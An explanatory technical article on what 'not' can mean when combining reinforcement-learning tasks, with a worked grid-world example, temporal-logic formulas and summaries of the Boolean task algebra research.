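# What negation means for reinforcement-learning tasks, and whether it can state what an agent must never do

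## Tasks, rewards and a small worked world

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a computer program, called an agent, learns to act through trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. The designer uses the reward to tell the agent what to do. For example, a robot that should get out of a maze quickly might lose a point for every second it spends inside.

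Designers also want to say what an agent should not do. Researchers have given "not", "and" and "or" exact meanings for reinforcement-learning tasks, so that an agent that has learned a few tasks can carry out logical combinations of them without further training. Whether this "not" can state a ban depends on what the rewards are attached to, and a very small example shows the difficulty.

### Why combine learned tasks

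The main reason is that reinforcement-learning methods generally need millions of samples of experience before an agent behaves well, as Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020) observe in *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*. An agent that will face many tasks over its lifetime can't practically learn each one from nothing. They instead train the agent on a few base tasks and build the behaviour for a new task out of what it already knows. This is called zero-shot composition because the agent gets no practice on the new task.

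Their first test was a grid of four rooms with a goal in the centre of each. They trained an agent on only two tasks, reaching either of the top rooms and reaching either of the left rooms. Combining these with "and", "or" and "not" yields 16 tasks, one for every possible selection of the four goals. One of them, "neither top nor left", sends the agent to the bottom-right room, although neither base task rewarded going there. With "or" alone, the two base tasks yield only three, which means that much of the gain comes from having "not".

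The gap widens as the number of goals grows. In a version with 40 goals, Nangue Tasse and colleagues needed 7 base tasks, compared with 40 for an earlier method that could only express "or". However, each base task takes more samples to learn than it would with ordinary methods, by a roughly constant factor, because the agent has to learn how to reach every goal, not just the closest one. Those extra samples would be wasted on an agent that only had one task to do.

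The idea also works outside small grids. In a simple video game with squares and circles in three colours, the same researchers trained an agent to collect blue objects and, separately, to collect squares. Without further training, the agent could then collect blue squares, or objects that were blue or square but not both.

### The map

The grid below is invented for illustration, and the figures computed on it are worked examples, not experimental results. Each `#` is a wall.

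```
  #      #      #      D2     D3     D4
  #      #      #      D1     #      D5
Green    G2     G1    Start  Blue   Red
```

The state is everything about the current situation that matters for what happens next. Here that is only the cell the agent is in, so there are eleven states while a run lasts. In each state the agent has five actions: up, down, left, right and "stay". Moving into a wall leaves the agent where it was.

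Blue is one move from the start, and red is one move beyond blue. A second route to red goes round the wall through D1 to D5, takes six moves and avoids blue. Green is three moves away in the other direction.

The agent can walk across a coloured cell like any other. A run (textbooks call it an "episode") ends only when the agent chooses "stay" in a coloured cell. The state in which a run ends is called a terminal state. For a run that ends in blue, the terminal state is "has stayed in blue", not "is standing on blue", a distinction that matters later.

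The rewards are as follows:

- Every move costs 0.1, including moves into a wall and moves off a coloured cell. Choosing "stay" in a plain cell also costs 0.1 and achieves nothing.
- Ending the run in a wanted cell pays 2.
- Ending it in an unwanted cell pays -0.1.

These numbers and the "stay" rule follow published experiments. Nangue Tasse and colleagues used a reward of 2 for a goal and -0.1 for everything else, with a "stay" action, in a four-room grid. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, used the same rewards in larger grids with up to 16 rooms.

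In this setting, a task is a reward function on a fixed environment. The map, the actions and the penalty for moving are the same in every task, and the designer can change only which endings give a reward of 2 and which give -0.1. In the task "Reach red", ending at red gives 2, while ending at blue or green gives -0.1. Crossing blue on the way to somewhere else therefore gives -0.1 in every task, the same as crossing a plain cell.

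Transitions on this map are deterministic, meaning each action has one certain result, unless a slip probability is given. Many environments have random transitions instead, where an action in a given state leads to each possible next state with some probability. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof model this with slips. With probability p, a move goes in one of the other three directions, each equally likely, while "stay" always works. If p were 0.3 here, an agent at the start that tried to walk left towards green would land on blue one time in ten.

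### Returns, policies and values

The return is the sum of rewards from some point to the end of the run. Walking from the start through blue to red and staying there gives rewards of -0.1, -0.1 and 2, for a return of 1.8. The detour gives six rewards of -0.1 and then the same 2, for a return of 1.4. On the task "reach red", the agent therefore gains 0.4 by going through blue instead of taking the detour.

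Many designers also discount future rewards, multiplying them by a factor a little below 1 for each step of delay. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, shows why a discount or something like it is usually necessary, using a short corridor with a reward of 1 at one end and no other rewards. Without a discount, every action in every cell has the same value, 1, because the agent can always reach the goal eventually. The values therefore don't favour shorter paths, or even moves towards the goal. A discount factor of 0.9 makes the shortest path the best one. The coloured world has no discount, but its penalty of 0.1 per move also favours shorter paths.

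A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, or gives each action a probability. The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect when it starts there and follows that policy. An optimal policy achieves the highest value in every state at once. Most of the methods for combining tasks work with a slightly finer quantity, the Q-value. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. It obeys a recursive rule, the Bellman equation, which without a discount reads

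$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state and the expectation averages over the places where the action may lead. Once a run has ended there is nothing more to collect, so the second term is zero. An agent that knows the Q-values needs no further planning: in each state it takes the action with the highest one, which Murphy calls the greedy action.

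For "reach red", the rule gives these values:

| Cell | Best achievable return | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.8 | right, onto blue |
| Blue | 1.9 | right, onto red |
| Red | 2.0 | stay |
| D1 | 1.7 | back to the start |
| D2 | 1.6 | either way |
| D3 | 1.7 | on towards red |
| D4 | 1.8 | on towards red |
| D5 | 1.9 | on towards red |
| G1 | 1.7 | back to the start |
| G2 | 1.6 | back towards the start |
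| Green | 1.5 | back towards the start |

From D1, red is five moves away by the detour and three moves away by going back through the start and blue, so an agent at D1 would turn round. The Q-value of stepping from the start to D1 is therefore 1.6, because it assumes the best behaviour afterwards, which is to step back and cross blue. A policy that commits to the whole detour gets a return of 1.4. Keeping the agent off the short way therefore requires a push at D1 as well as at the first step. At D2 the two ways are equally long, and from D3 onwards the detour is shorter.

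One can compute such a table directly with a known map, but a learning agent has to estimate it from experience. Q-learning, the method behind most of the experiments on combining tasks, starts with arbitrary estimates. After each step, the agent moves its estimate for the action it took towards the sum of the reward it received and the highest estimate for any action in the state it reached. With enough experience of every action in every state, a small table like this one settles on the right values. In large environments, a neural network replaces the table and some error remains.

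### "And", "or" and "not" on sets

A set is a collection of things, without order or repetition. Three operations on sets correspond to the logical words "or", "and" and "not". The union of two sets holds whatever is in at least one of them, the intersection holds whatever is in both, and the complement of a set holds whatever is not in it. A complement makes sense only relative to some larger collection fixed in advance. For example, the complement of blue is red and green if the collection is blue, red and green, but only red if the collection is blue and red.

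Here the larger collection is the goal set, the places where a run may end, which are blue, red and green. Tasks in this family differ only in which endings give a reward of 2, so each task is identified by its set of wanted goals. Three goals have eight subsets, so there are eight tasks. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that combining tasks by "or", "and" and "not" always gives the same answer as taking the union, intersection or complement of their sets of wanted goals. At each ending, "or" gives the larger of the two tasks' rewards, "and" gives the smaller, and "not" swaps the two possible rewards.

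| Task | Blue pays | Red pays | Green pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: blue or red | 2 | 2 | -0.1 |
| B: red or green | -0.1 | 2 | 2 |
| A or B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A and B | -0.1 | 2 | -0.1 |
| not A | -0.1 | -0.1 | 2 |

The empty subset is also a task, in which every ending gives a reward of -0.1. The agent still has to end its run somewhere, because otherwise it loses 0.1 per step for ever. The quickest way to end is to stay on the nearest coloured cell. From the start that cell is blue, so the agent walks there and stays, for a return of -0.2. Leaving blue out of the subset therefore doesn't keep the agent away from it.

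Combining sets of goals is easy, but the agent also needs a policy for the combined task, and ordinary values don't contain enough information to provide one. On task A the value of the start is 1.9, which is the return for stopping in blue. It doesn't give the return for stopping in red, the farther goal, which is the only goal of "A and B". An agent that had stored only its best returns on A and B couldn't in general work out what to do on the combined task. Nangue Tasse and colleagues solve this with extended value functions, which keep a separate value for each intended goal. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof show that, when transitions are deterministic, two extended value functions are enough to build the optimal policy for every task in the family, however many goals there are.

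### The question

Nangue Tasse and colleagues hoped that writing tasks as logical expressions would help with misspecified rewards, a well-known weakness of reinforcement learning. As Murphy describes it, an agent may maximise the reward it was given and still not do what the user wanted. A person can at least read and check a logical expression, and an instruction like "not blue" looks very clear.

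Suppose, then, that a designer says "not blue" to an agent at the start of this map. If red and green are both acceptable places to finish, the agent has three sensible courses:

| Course | Moves | Touches blue | Return if the ending pays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To red, straight through blue | 2 | yes | 1.8 |
| To green | 3 | no | 1.7 |
| To red, by the detour | 6 | no | 1.4 |

The words alone don't determine what the agent will do. They could mean that the run should end somewhere other than blue, that the agent should never step on blue, or that blue is something bad to get away from. Each meaning requires a different reward function or something that a reward for where the run ends cannot express.

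## Choosing which "not" is meant

Instructions to robots are often as ambiguous as "not blue". Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues collected 441 mission requirements, nearly all from tools that robot developers use, and found that most were ambiguous (*Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, 2019). "Not blue" has at least five meanings that can be defined exactly. Applying each "not" to the task "reach blue" shows how they differ.

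- Complement: the run should end in a listed goal other than blue. Red and green now pay 2, and blue pays -0.1.
- Avoidance: the agent should never be on the blue cell. If $s_t$ is the agent's cell after $t$ steps, then $s_t \neq \text{blue}$ for every $t$.
- Sign reversal: the new reward is the old one multiplied by minus one, $r'(s,a) = -r(s,a)$.
- Weight zero: the reward for ending a run is a weighted sum, $w_{b}\phi_{b} + w_{r}\phi_{r} + w_{g}\phi_{g}$, where each $\phi$ is 1 if the run ends in that colour and 0 otherwise. "Not blue" sets $w_b$ to 0 and leaves the other weights alone.
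- Constraint: the agent maximises its return subject to $N \leq d$, where $N$ is the number of times it enters blue and $d$ is a limit that the designer picks.

The table shows the agent's best behaviour from the start of the coloured world, first with no other instruction and then when the designer also wants the run to end in red or green.

| Reading | "Not blue" alone | With red and green both wanted |
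|---|---|---|
| Complement | Walks through blue to red, 1.8 | The same |
| Avoidance | Anything that stays off blue, including standing still | Walks to green, 1.7 |
| Sign reversal | Never ends its run, gaining 0.1 per step | Walks through blue to red, 1.8 |
| Weight zero | Ends in blue, -0.1 | Walks through blue to red, 1.8 |
| Constraint, one entry allowed | Anything with at most one entry, including standing still | Walks through blue to red, 1.8 |

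When red and green are both goals, the agent crosses blue under four of the five readings of "not". Only the avoidance reading keeps it off blue, and the agent loses just 0.1 as a result.

Two entries in the middle column may look like mistakes. Reversing the whole reward also reverses the penalty for moving, so every step earns 0.1 and the agent has no reason to stop. It can pace on and off blue forever. A more sensible design reverses only the rewards for endings, so that blue gives -2 and red and green give 0.1. The agent then walks through blue to red, for a return of -0.1. (The right-hand column assumes this version, with the reward for red and green raised to 2.) Under weight zero, ending in blue gives 0 while the other endings still give -0.1. Blue is also the nearest ending, so the agent stops there, which is reasonable if "not blue" meant "never mind about blue".

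### What each reading is good for

The complement suits tasks where only the outcome matters. In the video game that Nangue Tasse and colleagues used, the agent collects an object with a separate pick-up action, so walking over a blue circle on the way to a beige one does no harm. The complement also gives the agent a goal to reach, as long as the list contains another one. It follows the logical rules for "not" as well, since joining a task and its complement with "or" makes every goal a wanted one, and joining them with "and" leaves none.

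Avoidance is for places where merely being there does damage. Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2024), in *Run-Time Task Composition with Safety Semantics*, give the example of a waste truck that must keep out of residential areas while it carries hazardous waste. The complement would only stop the truck from ending its route in one. They write that "a more standard semantics for negation is avoidance", and most people would probably expect a rule like this to mean that too. Permanently walling off residential areas would not work, because the same truck has to enter them on other trips to collect ordinary rubbish.

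Sign reversal works best for things that come in degrees and that the designer is willing to trade off against other goals. *The Option Keyboard* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2021) attaches to each skill a "cumulant", a number that the agent receives at every step, and builds new skills from weighted sums of these numbers. If one cumulant goes with walking and another with grasping, their sum encourages doing both at once, while walking minus grasping produces an agent that walks and avoids grasping things. Because cumulants arrive at every step, the minus sign can penalise an activity while it is happening. In the coloured world, the reward for blue arrives only at the end of a run, so reversing it can only discourage ending there. A large enough reward elsewhere will outweigh even a penalty applied at every step.

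There is one setting in which flipping a sign does produce a ban. Signal temporal logic is a language for rules about measured quantities, and it gives each run a score that is positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks it. As Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, set out, "eventually" takes the highest score over time, "always" takes the lowest, and "not" multiplies by minus one. Suppose each cell in the coloured world scores 0.5 minus its distance from blue in moves. Blue scores 0.5, the start and red score -0.5, and every other cell scores less. The walk through blue to red has a highest score of 0.5, so it satisfies "eventually blue". After the flip it scores -0.5 and fails. The walk to green never scores above -0.5, so after the flip it scores 0.5 and passes. In symbols,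 if $h$ is the score of a cell,

$$-\max_t h(s_t) = \min_t \left(-h(s_t)\right)$$

and the right-hand side is the score for "always not blue". This works because the score depends on the single worst moment. A return is a sum, so good steps later on can make up for a bad one.

A weight of zero is the right choice when someone withdraws a request. If a household robot no longer needs to fetch milk, it should stop looking for milk, but it needn't avoid it. In the scheme of Barreto and colleagues, an agent that uses one basic skill alone gives every other cumulant a weight of zero, so those cumulants don't influence what it does. For the same reason, giving something harmful a weight of zero doesn't keep the agent away from it.

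A constraint suits tasks where some contact is tolerable or unavoidable. Menghi and colleagues include it in their catalogue of patterns for robot missions, with the example of a cleaning robot that should not clean a room more than three times. A limit of zero entries is the same as avoidance. With any higher limit, the designer should expect the agent to use the allowance whenever that increases its reward. In the table, the agent uses its one permitted entry to gain 0.1.

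### Where the "not" goes

The complement and avoidance are the easiest readings to confuse. They differ mainly in scope, meaning how much of the sentence the "not" applies to. The difference is visible in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for rules about whole runs. LTL adds words for time to "and", "or" and "not", including F for "eventually" and G for "always". If "blue" is true whenever the agent is on the blue cell, then "F blue" means that the agent is on blue at some step. This is the simplest way to write a goal.

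There are two places to put the "not". Putting it inside gives "F not-blue", which means that at some step the agent is somewhere other than blue. The walk through blue to red satisfies this. In fact every run from the start does, because the start isn't blue. Putting it outside gives "not F blue", which means that there is no step at which the agent is on blue. That is a ban, and it is equivalent to "G not-blue". The proof uses the usual definition of G, which Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, also adopt: "always $\varphi$" means "not eventually not $\varphi$". Taking $\varphi$ to be "not blue" gives

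$$\mathsf{G}\,\lnot\text{blue} \;=\; \lnot\mathsf{F}\,\lnot\lnot\text{blue} \quad \text{(definition of G)}$$
$$\phantom{\mathsf{G}\,\lnot\text{blue}} \;=\; \lnot\mathsf{F}\,\text{blue} \quad \text{(the two inner "not"s cancel)}$$

The complement has its "not" on the inside, but it requires more than "F not-blue" because it concerns where the run ends. Let "end" be true at the step where the run finishes. The designer must choose where to put the "not" and whether "blue" means ending at blue or being at blue.

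| | Ending in blue | Being on blue |
|---|---|---|
| "Not" inside | F (end and not-blue): the complement | F not-blue: true of every run from the start |
| "Not" outside | not F (end and blue): the run never ends in blue | not F blue: avoidance |

A run can end only once, so the two formulas in the "ending in blue" column agree on every run that ends. They differ only if the agent wanders for ever. This explains why the task algebra can manage with a single "not". As Leahy and colleagues point out, a run in that algebra produces just one label, at the end. The inside and outside readings of "not" differ only when the places the agent passes through count too.

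People who write such formulas by hand often get them wrong. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students on a logic course, and researchers who had encountered LTL before, to translate English sentences into LTL. The students got 47% of their answers wrong and the researchers 28%. Both groups did better at translating formulas into English, with error rates of about 23% and 15%. The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out an "always". A designer who made that mistake here would write "not-blue" instead of "G not-blue". The formula would apply only to the first step, so the agent would satisfy it before making a move.

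Scope is ambiguous again when a sentence contains both a ban and a choice of goals. Fushimi and colleagues discuss the instruction to "reach B or reach C while avoiding A", where the ban on A may apply to C alone or to both goals. The same ambiguity arises in the coloured world with "reach red or reach green while avoiding blue". If the ban applies only to green, the agent may walk through blue to red and get 1.8. If it applies to both, the most the agent can get is 1.7, by going to green.

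### A ban gives the agent nowhere to go

An agent that stays at the start for ever satisfies "G not-blue", because the formula doesn't require it to go anywhere. Doing nothing also satisfies mutual exclusion, a standard rule for programs that run side by side. The rule forbids two programs from being in their "critical sections", such as the part that writes to a shared file, at the same time. Lamport remarks in *Liveness* that an algorithm in which no program ever enters its critical section trivially satisfies it. He classes such rules as safety properties, meaning that if a run breaks one, some finite part of the run is enough to show it. A requirement that something must eventually happen, such as "F green", is different, because however long the agent has waited, it might still reach green.

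In the coloured world, the penalty of 0.1 per step hides the problem. If every ending gives a reward of -0.1 and blue is forbidden, the agent does best by walking to green, for a return of -0.4, because waiting would eventually incur a larger total penalty. Without the step penalty, standing still would return 0, which is higher than the return from any permitted ending.

Random slips make inaction even more attractive. In the earlier example, any move from the start may land on blue, whichever direction the agent chose. The agent can be certain of never entering blue only if it never leaves the start, so a designer who insists on certainty will get an agent that does nothing.

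A ban therefore usually has to be joined to a goal. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) translate the instruction to visit street 5 while never entering parking lot 2 as "F street 5 and G not-parking lot 2". The corresponding rule here is "F (end and not-blue) and G not-blue", which combines the complement with avoidance and sends the agent to green.

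Another way to join them is with "until". Pannacci and colleagues use a grid world where the agent must collect an egg and a pickaxe and then reach a door, without touching lava. They write this as a chain: no lava until the egg, then no lava until the pickaxe, then no lava until the door. "Until" requires the agent to reach the door eventually, so standing still fails. The ban also ends at the door, which makes no difference if the run ends there but would matter for a robot that carries on working.

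### Questions to ask the designer

Schön and colleagues built a translator that produces a formula by answering fixed questions about an instruction, such as "Must the robot never go to a certain place?" It has to answer them from the instruction's wording, without asking the user. The wording of an instruction like "not blue" doesn't show which "not" is meant, so somebody has to ask the user.

Showing the designer specific routes, as Fushimi and colleagues suggest for ambiguous instructions, may help settle whether passing through blue is allowed. One route could go through blue to red, and another to green. If both are acceptable, the designer wants the complement, or weight zero if ending in blue would also be acceptable. If the route through blue is unacceptable, the ban has to cover the whole path.

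The meaning of a ban also depends on when passing through counts as a violation. Menghi and colleagues have separate patterns for bans that last the whole mission, bans that hold until some event and bans that begin after it. Words such as "unless" are easy to misread. In an example from *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o, an older language model, treated an "unless" clause in an aerospace requirement as a simple "not", when it meant that something should hold until a condition occurred.

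To find out whether the agent may break the ban for enough reward, a designer can ask what should happen if red gave a reward of 1,000 instead of 2. If the designer would then let the agent cross blue, a penalty for each entry can express the rule. If the designer would allow occasional crossings, but no more than that however large the reward, the rule should be a constraint. If the agent must still never cross, no finite penalty states the rule exactly.

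The choice depends partly on whether doing nothing is acceptable. Suppose someone blocks both G1 and D1, leaving blue as the only way out of the start. The agent can no longer both keep the ban and finish its run. If blue is hazardous waste, the designer would presumably want the truck to stop and wait for help, but if blue is a mopped floor, crossing it is probably better than waiting indefinitely.

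## Computing the complement of a goal-reaching task

An agent can compute the complement of a task with a few additions and subtractions on values it has already learned. The method comes from the Boolean task algebra of Nangue Tasse and colleagues. A Boolean algebra is a collection, such as the subsets of a fixed set, whose members follow the usual laws of logic under "and", "or" and "not". Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that tasks can form a Boolean algebra, and that with the right kind of value function, an agent can apply the same logic to the values it has learned.

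### What the tasks must have in common

The algebra covers families of tasks that meet four conditions:

- All the tasks have the same states, actions and transitions.
- The transitions are deterministic.
- Rewards differ between tasks only at the terminal states.
- Each terminal state pays one of two amounts, a high one or a low one.

The coloured world meets all four conditions. Many robot tasks come close to meeting the first and third, because the building stays the same while the destination changes. The fourth is there for the logic, because with more than two reward values, "not" can change its meaning when the highest and lowest rewards change, as Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2025) point out in *Composition and Zero-Shot Transfer with Lattice Structures in Reinforcement Learning*.

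Every such family has two bounding tasks. In the universal task every ending pays the high reward, and in the empty task every ending pays the low one. If $r_U$ and $r_\varnothing$ are their reward functions, the complement of a task $M$ has the reward

$$r_{\lnot M} = r_U + r_\varnothing - r_M$$

If $M$ is "reach blue", then under its complement, ending in blue gives a reward of 2 - 0.1 - 2 = -0.1 and ending in red gives 2 - 0.1 + 0.1 = 2, so the two rewards are swapped. A move gives -0.1 - 0.1 + 0.1 = -0.1, so the penalty for moving is unchanged, whereas reversing the sign of every reward would turn it into a reward of 0.1.

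This "not" obeys the laws of logic when combined with "or" (which takes the larger of two rewards) and "and" (which takes the smaller), so a designer can rearrange an expression before giving it to the agent. For example, "not (blue or red)" is the same task as "not blue and not red", and "not not blue" is the same task as "blue".

### Why ordinary values are not enough

Ordinary Q-values fail for "not", as they did for "and". The table shows the result of applying the same formula to them when the agent is standing on the blue cell.

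| Task | Stay in blue | Move on to red |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Empty | -0.1 | -0.2 |
| Reach blue | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Universal + empty - reach blue | -0.1 | -0.1 |
| Correct values for "not blue" | -0.1 | 1.9 |

The shortcut gives stopping in blue the same value as moving on to red, so the agent may stop in blue, where it was told not to finish. The error comes from the 1.8 in the third row, which is the return for stepping onto red, coming back and finishing in blue. That is the best an agent can do on "reach blue" after moving right. The formula instead requires the value of finishing in red on that task, which is not in the table.

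### Extended value functions

Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore give the value function an extra input, the goal $g$ that the agent is aiming for. They also change the reward so that the agent has to finish at that goal:

$$\bar r(s,g,a) = \begin{cases} \bar r_{\min} & \text{if the run ends in a goal other than } g \\ r(s,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\bar r_{\min}$ is a penalty large enough that ending in the wrong place is never worthwhile. The extended value function then follows the same recursive rule as an ordinary one, separately for each goal:

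$$\bar Q^*(s,g,a) = \bar r(s,g,a) + \max_{a'} \bar Q^*(s',g,a')$$

The penalty is guaranteed to be large enough if its size is at least the gap between the lowest and highest rewards multiplied by the diameter of the environment, which is the longest of the shortest trips between any two states. On the coloured map, that trip is seven moves, between green and D4, so the penalty should be -2.1 × 7 = -14.7 or lower. The figures below use -20. In practice, one can use the lowest number the computer can store.

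The penalty applies only to ending in the wrong goal, so an agent aiming for red can still cross blue on the way.

To learn these values, the agent starts with an empty list of goals and adds each terminal state it reaches. After every step, it updates its estimates for all the goals found so far, so a step towards green also improves its estimates for red. When a run ends, the agent uses the real reward for the goal where it ended and the penalty for all the others. If it never finds a goal during training, that goal will be missing from every negation computed later.

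Taking the highest value over all goals in an extended value function recovers the ordinary Q-value, because an agent that is free to choose its goal will aim for the best one. *World Value Functions* (2022), which uses a newer name for the same idea, proves that these functions have "mastery", meaning that they encode how to reach every reachable goal, even goals that the training task did not reward. For example, an agent trained only on "reach blue" also learns how to reach green, and that green gives a low reward.

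### "Not blue", worked through

The next table gives the extended values of the start cell. Blue is one move away, red two and green three.

| Task | Aiming for blue | Aiming for red | Aiming for green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Empty | -0.2 | -0.3 | -0.4 |
| Reach blue | 1.9 | -0.3 | -0.4 |
| Not blue | -0.2 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

The last row is the first plus the second minus the third. For red, this gives 1.8 - 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.8. The best goal for "not blue" is therefore red.

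To pick a move, the agent does the same sum for each action. It then takes the action with the highest value for any goal:

| First action | Aiming for blue | Aiming for red | Aiming for green | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, onto blue | -0.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Left, onto G1 | -0.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Up, onto D1 | -0.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Stay, or down into the wall | -0.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

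The agent steps right, onto blue. Staying there is worth at most -0.1, while moving on to red is worth 1.9, so this time it moves on. It then stays in red and gets a return of 1.8, the highest possible on the task. The agent crosses blue even though the computation worked correctly.

### Why the sum gives the right answer

The proof that adding and subtracting values solves a new task works because, once the goal is fixed, the optimal behaviour is the same in every task. This matters because values come from optimal behaviour, and different tasks usually need different behaviour.

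Suppose the agent is aiming for green. Any other ending costs it 20, so it goes to green if it can. The moves on the way cost the same in every task, which means that the best route is also the same. Two tasks can differ only in the reward at the very end. Each extended value is therefore the sum of two parts:

$$\bar Q^*_M(s,g,a) = C(s,g,a) + r_M(g)$$

$C$ is the total reward on the way to the goal, which is -0.3 for green from the start, and $r_M(g)$ is what task $M$ pays for ending there. Putting this into the formula for "not" gives

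$$(C + r_U) + (C + r_\varnothing) - (C + r_M) = C + (r_U + r_\varnothing - r_M)$$

The formula adds $C$, the reward collected along the route, twice and subtracts it once, leaving one copy. The bracket on the right is the complement's reward, so the whole expression is the complement's extended value. "Or" and "and" are simpler, because the larger of $C + r_1$ and $C + r_2$ is $C$ plus the larger reward, and likewise for the smaller. If the agent can't reach a goal, every task assigns the same value to aiming for it, and the formula returns that value.

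The formula is only approximate when transitions are random rather than deterministic, because the best route to one goal can then depend on which other goals are wanted.

The proof also shows that "and", "or" and "not" can change which goal the agent heads for but not how it gets there, because the route to each goal is the same in every task. The shortest way from the start to red goes through blue, so no expression will make the agent take the detour. In seven of the eight tasks in the coloured world, an agent at the start will go onto blue. The exception is "green only", where the agent avoids blue only because green is in the other direction.

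Nangue Tasse (2024) mentions a further weakness in the doctoral thesis *Towards Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Through Temporal Logics and Zero-Shot Composition*. The algebra guarantees that a combination of tasks has the right meaning, but not that the original tasks had the right rewards. This matters more for "not" than for the other two operations. Suppose a designer sets up "collect blue objects" and forgets to mark one blue object as wanted. The original agent merely passes up an object it could have collected. In "not blue", the same mistake makes that blue object one of the agent's goals.

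### The first experiments

In the four-room experiment, Nangue Tasse and colleagues chose "top" and "left" as base tasks because together they distinguish all four rooms. The top-left room is both, the top-right room is only "top", the bottom-left room is only "left", and the bottom-right room is neither. An expression can therefore specify any single room, and joining such expressions with "or" can specify any selection of rooms.

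$K$ yes-or-no questions can distinguish $2^K$ goals, and those goals have $2^{2^K}$ subsets. Six base tasks would be enough for more than ten quintillion combinations, but only if the environment has 64 goals. The coloured world has only three goals, so two base tasks give eight combinations instead of 16.

Computing "not" also requires the extended value functions of the universal and empty tasks, which the count of base tasks omits. The full method therefore learns four functions for the four rooms.

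With exact values in a small grid, the composed policies were optimal, as the theory predicts. The researchers then deliberately broke some of the theory's conditions. One change added a small bonus for being near a goal, at most 0.1 per step. The other ended a run only at the current task's goals, so the agent could pass through other goals as if they were ordinary cells. They tested the changes separately and together, running all 16 tasks for 100,000 episodes from random starting positions. For most tasks, the policies were still optimal or very close to it. This is reassuring for designers whose environments don't fit the theory exactly, although both the grid and the bonus were small.

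The video game was a harder test because the agent had to learn from colour images of 84 by 84 pixels. A neural network estimated the values from the current image and an image of the goal. The researchers tested three combinations over 1,000 episodes from random positions, and the agent managed all of them: "blue or square", "blue and square", and "blue or square but not both".

Only the last of these combinations contains a "not", and only as part of a longer expression, "(blue or square) and not (blue and square)". The experiment is therefore better evidence for combining tasks in general than for negation by itself. The two base tasks also don't distinguish beige objects from purple ones, so combining them can produce the task "not blue" but not the task "purple".

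In a second version, the researchers added "purple" as a third base task and placed the objects at random in every episode. They also removed the pick-up action, so touching a wanted object collected it and ended the episode. The learned values had deep dips around such objects, because an agent that touches one can't go on to any other. The agent could still carry out the combinations they tried, but again only one of these used "not".

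### Two learned functions are enough

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof show that most of this training is unnecessary. A "slice" of an extended value function is the set of all its values for one goal. By the proof above, a slice depends on the task only through the reward at that goal, and since there are just two possible rewards, each slice can take only two forms. It is the same as in the universal task if the goal has the higher reward, and the same as in the empty task otherwise.

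In the table of values for the start, the row for "reach blue" is 1.9, -0.3, -0.4. The first number comes from the universal row and the other two from the empty row. The row for "not blue" uses the opposite source for each goal, which gives -0.2, 1.8, 1.7. The agent can take the complement of {blue}, which is {red, green}, and copy the matching slices without adding or subtracting anything.

Longer expressions benefit more from being computed on goal sets. For example, an agent might be required to do exactly one of the tasks "blue or red" and "red or green". The original method combines whole tables of values with one "or", two "and"s and one "not". On goal sets, the answer is {blue, green}, and the agent copies two slices from the universal function and one from the empty function. A designer can also read this set before the agent moves and check afterwards whether the run ended at one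 of the goals in it.

In the master's thesis *A Task Algebra For Agents In Reinforcement Learning*, Nangue Tasse (2020) had already proved that such tasks behave exactly like sets of goals. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof attribute the observation that the values take only two forms to *Generalisation in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning through Logical Composition*, a 2022 paper from Nangue Tasse's group. Their own paper proves the result in full and measures how much work it saves.

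The saving in training grows slowly with the number of goals. The original method learns the two bounding tasks plus enough base tasks to tell all the goals apart:

| Goals | Functions in the original method | Functions in the goal-set method |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 16 | 6 | 2 |

Each function has a slice for every goal, so the agent must still learn to reach all of them. With 16 goals, it learns 32 slices instead of 96. The two functions can be those of any task and its complement, not just the universal and empty tasks, because together they contain both forms of every slice.

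Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof compared the methods in grids of 4, 9 and 16 rooms, with 4, 8 and 16 goals. They gave every value function the same amount of training, so the original method used two to three times as much in total. The goal-set method still had higher returns until both methods reached the best possible policy. They suspect this is because taking the larger or smaller of two unfinished estimates mixes entries from different tables, while copying keeps each slice whole. The goal-set method also built new tasks faster, and its lead widened as the number of goals grew.

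The results in the video game were less one-sided. Both methods ended with similar returns. The original method needed fewer training steps per network but took longer overall because it had to train four networks instead of two. The researchers also tried an office grid, with tasks such as delivering coffee without breaking any decorations, and a simulated robot with continuous movements. Extra base tasks did not improve performance in either. A designer who has deterministic transitions and two terminal rewards therefore seems to have little reason to train base tasks.

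### From an instruction to an expression

A language model can write the expression. Cohen, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2025) built a system for this in *Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning*. It works in a grid world containing keys, balls and boxes in six colours, for a total of 18 kinds of object. The agent gets an instruction such as "pick up a red object that is not a ball", which corresponds to "red and not ball".

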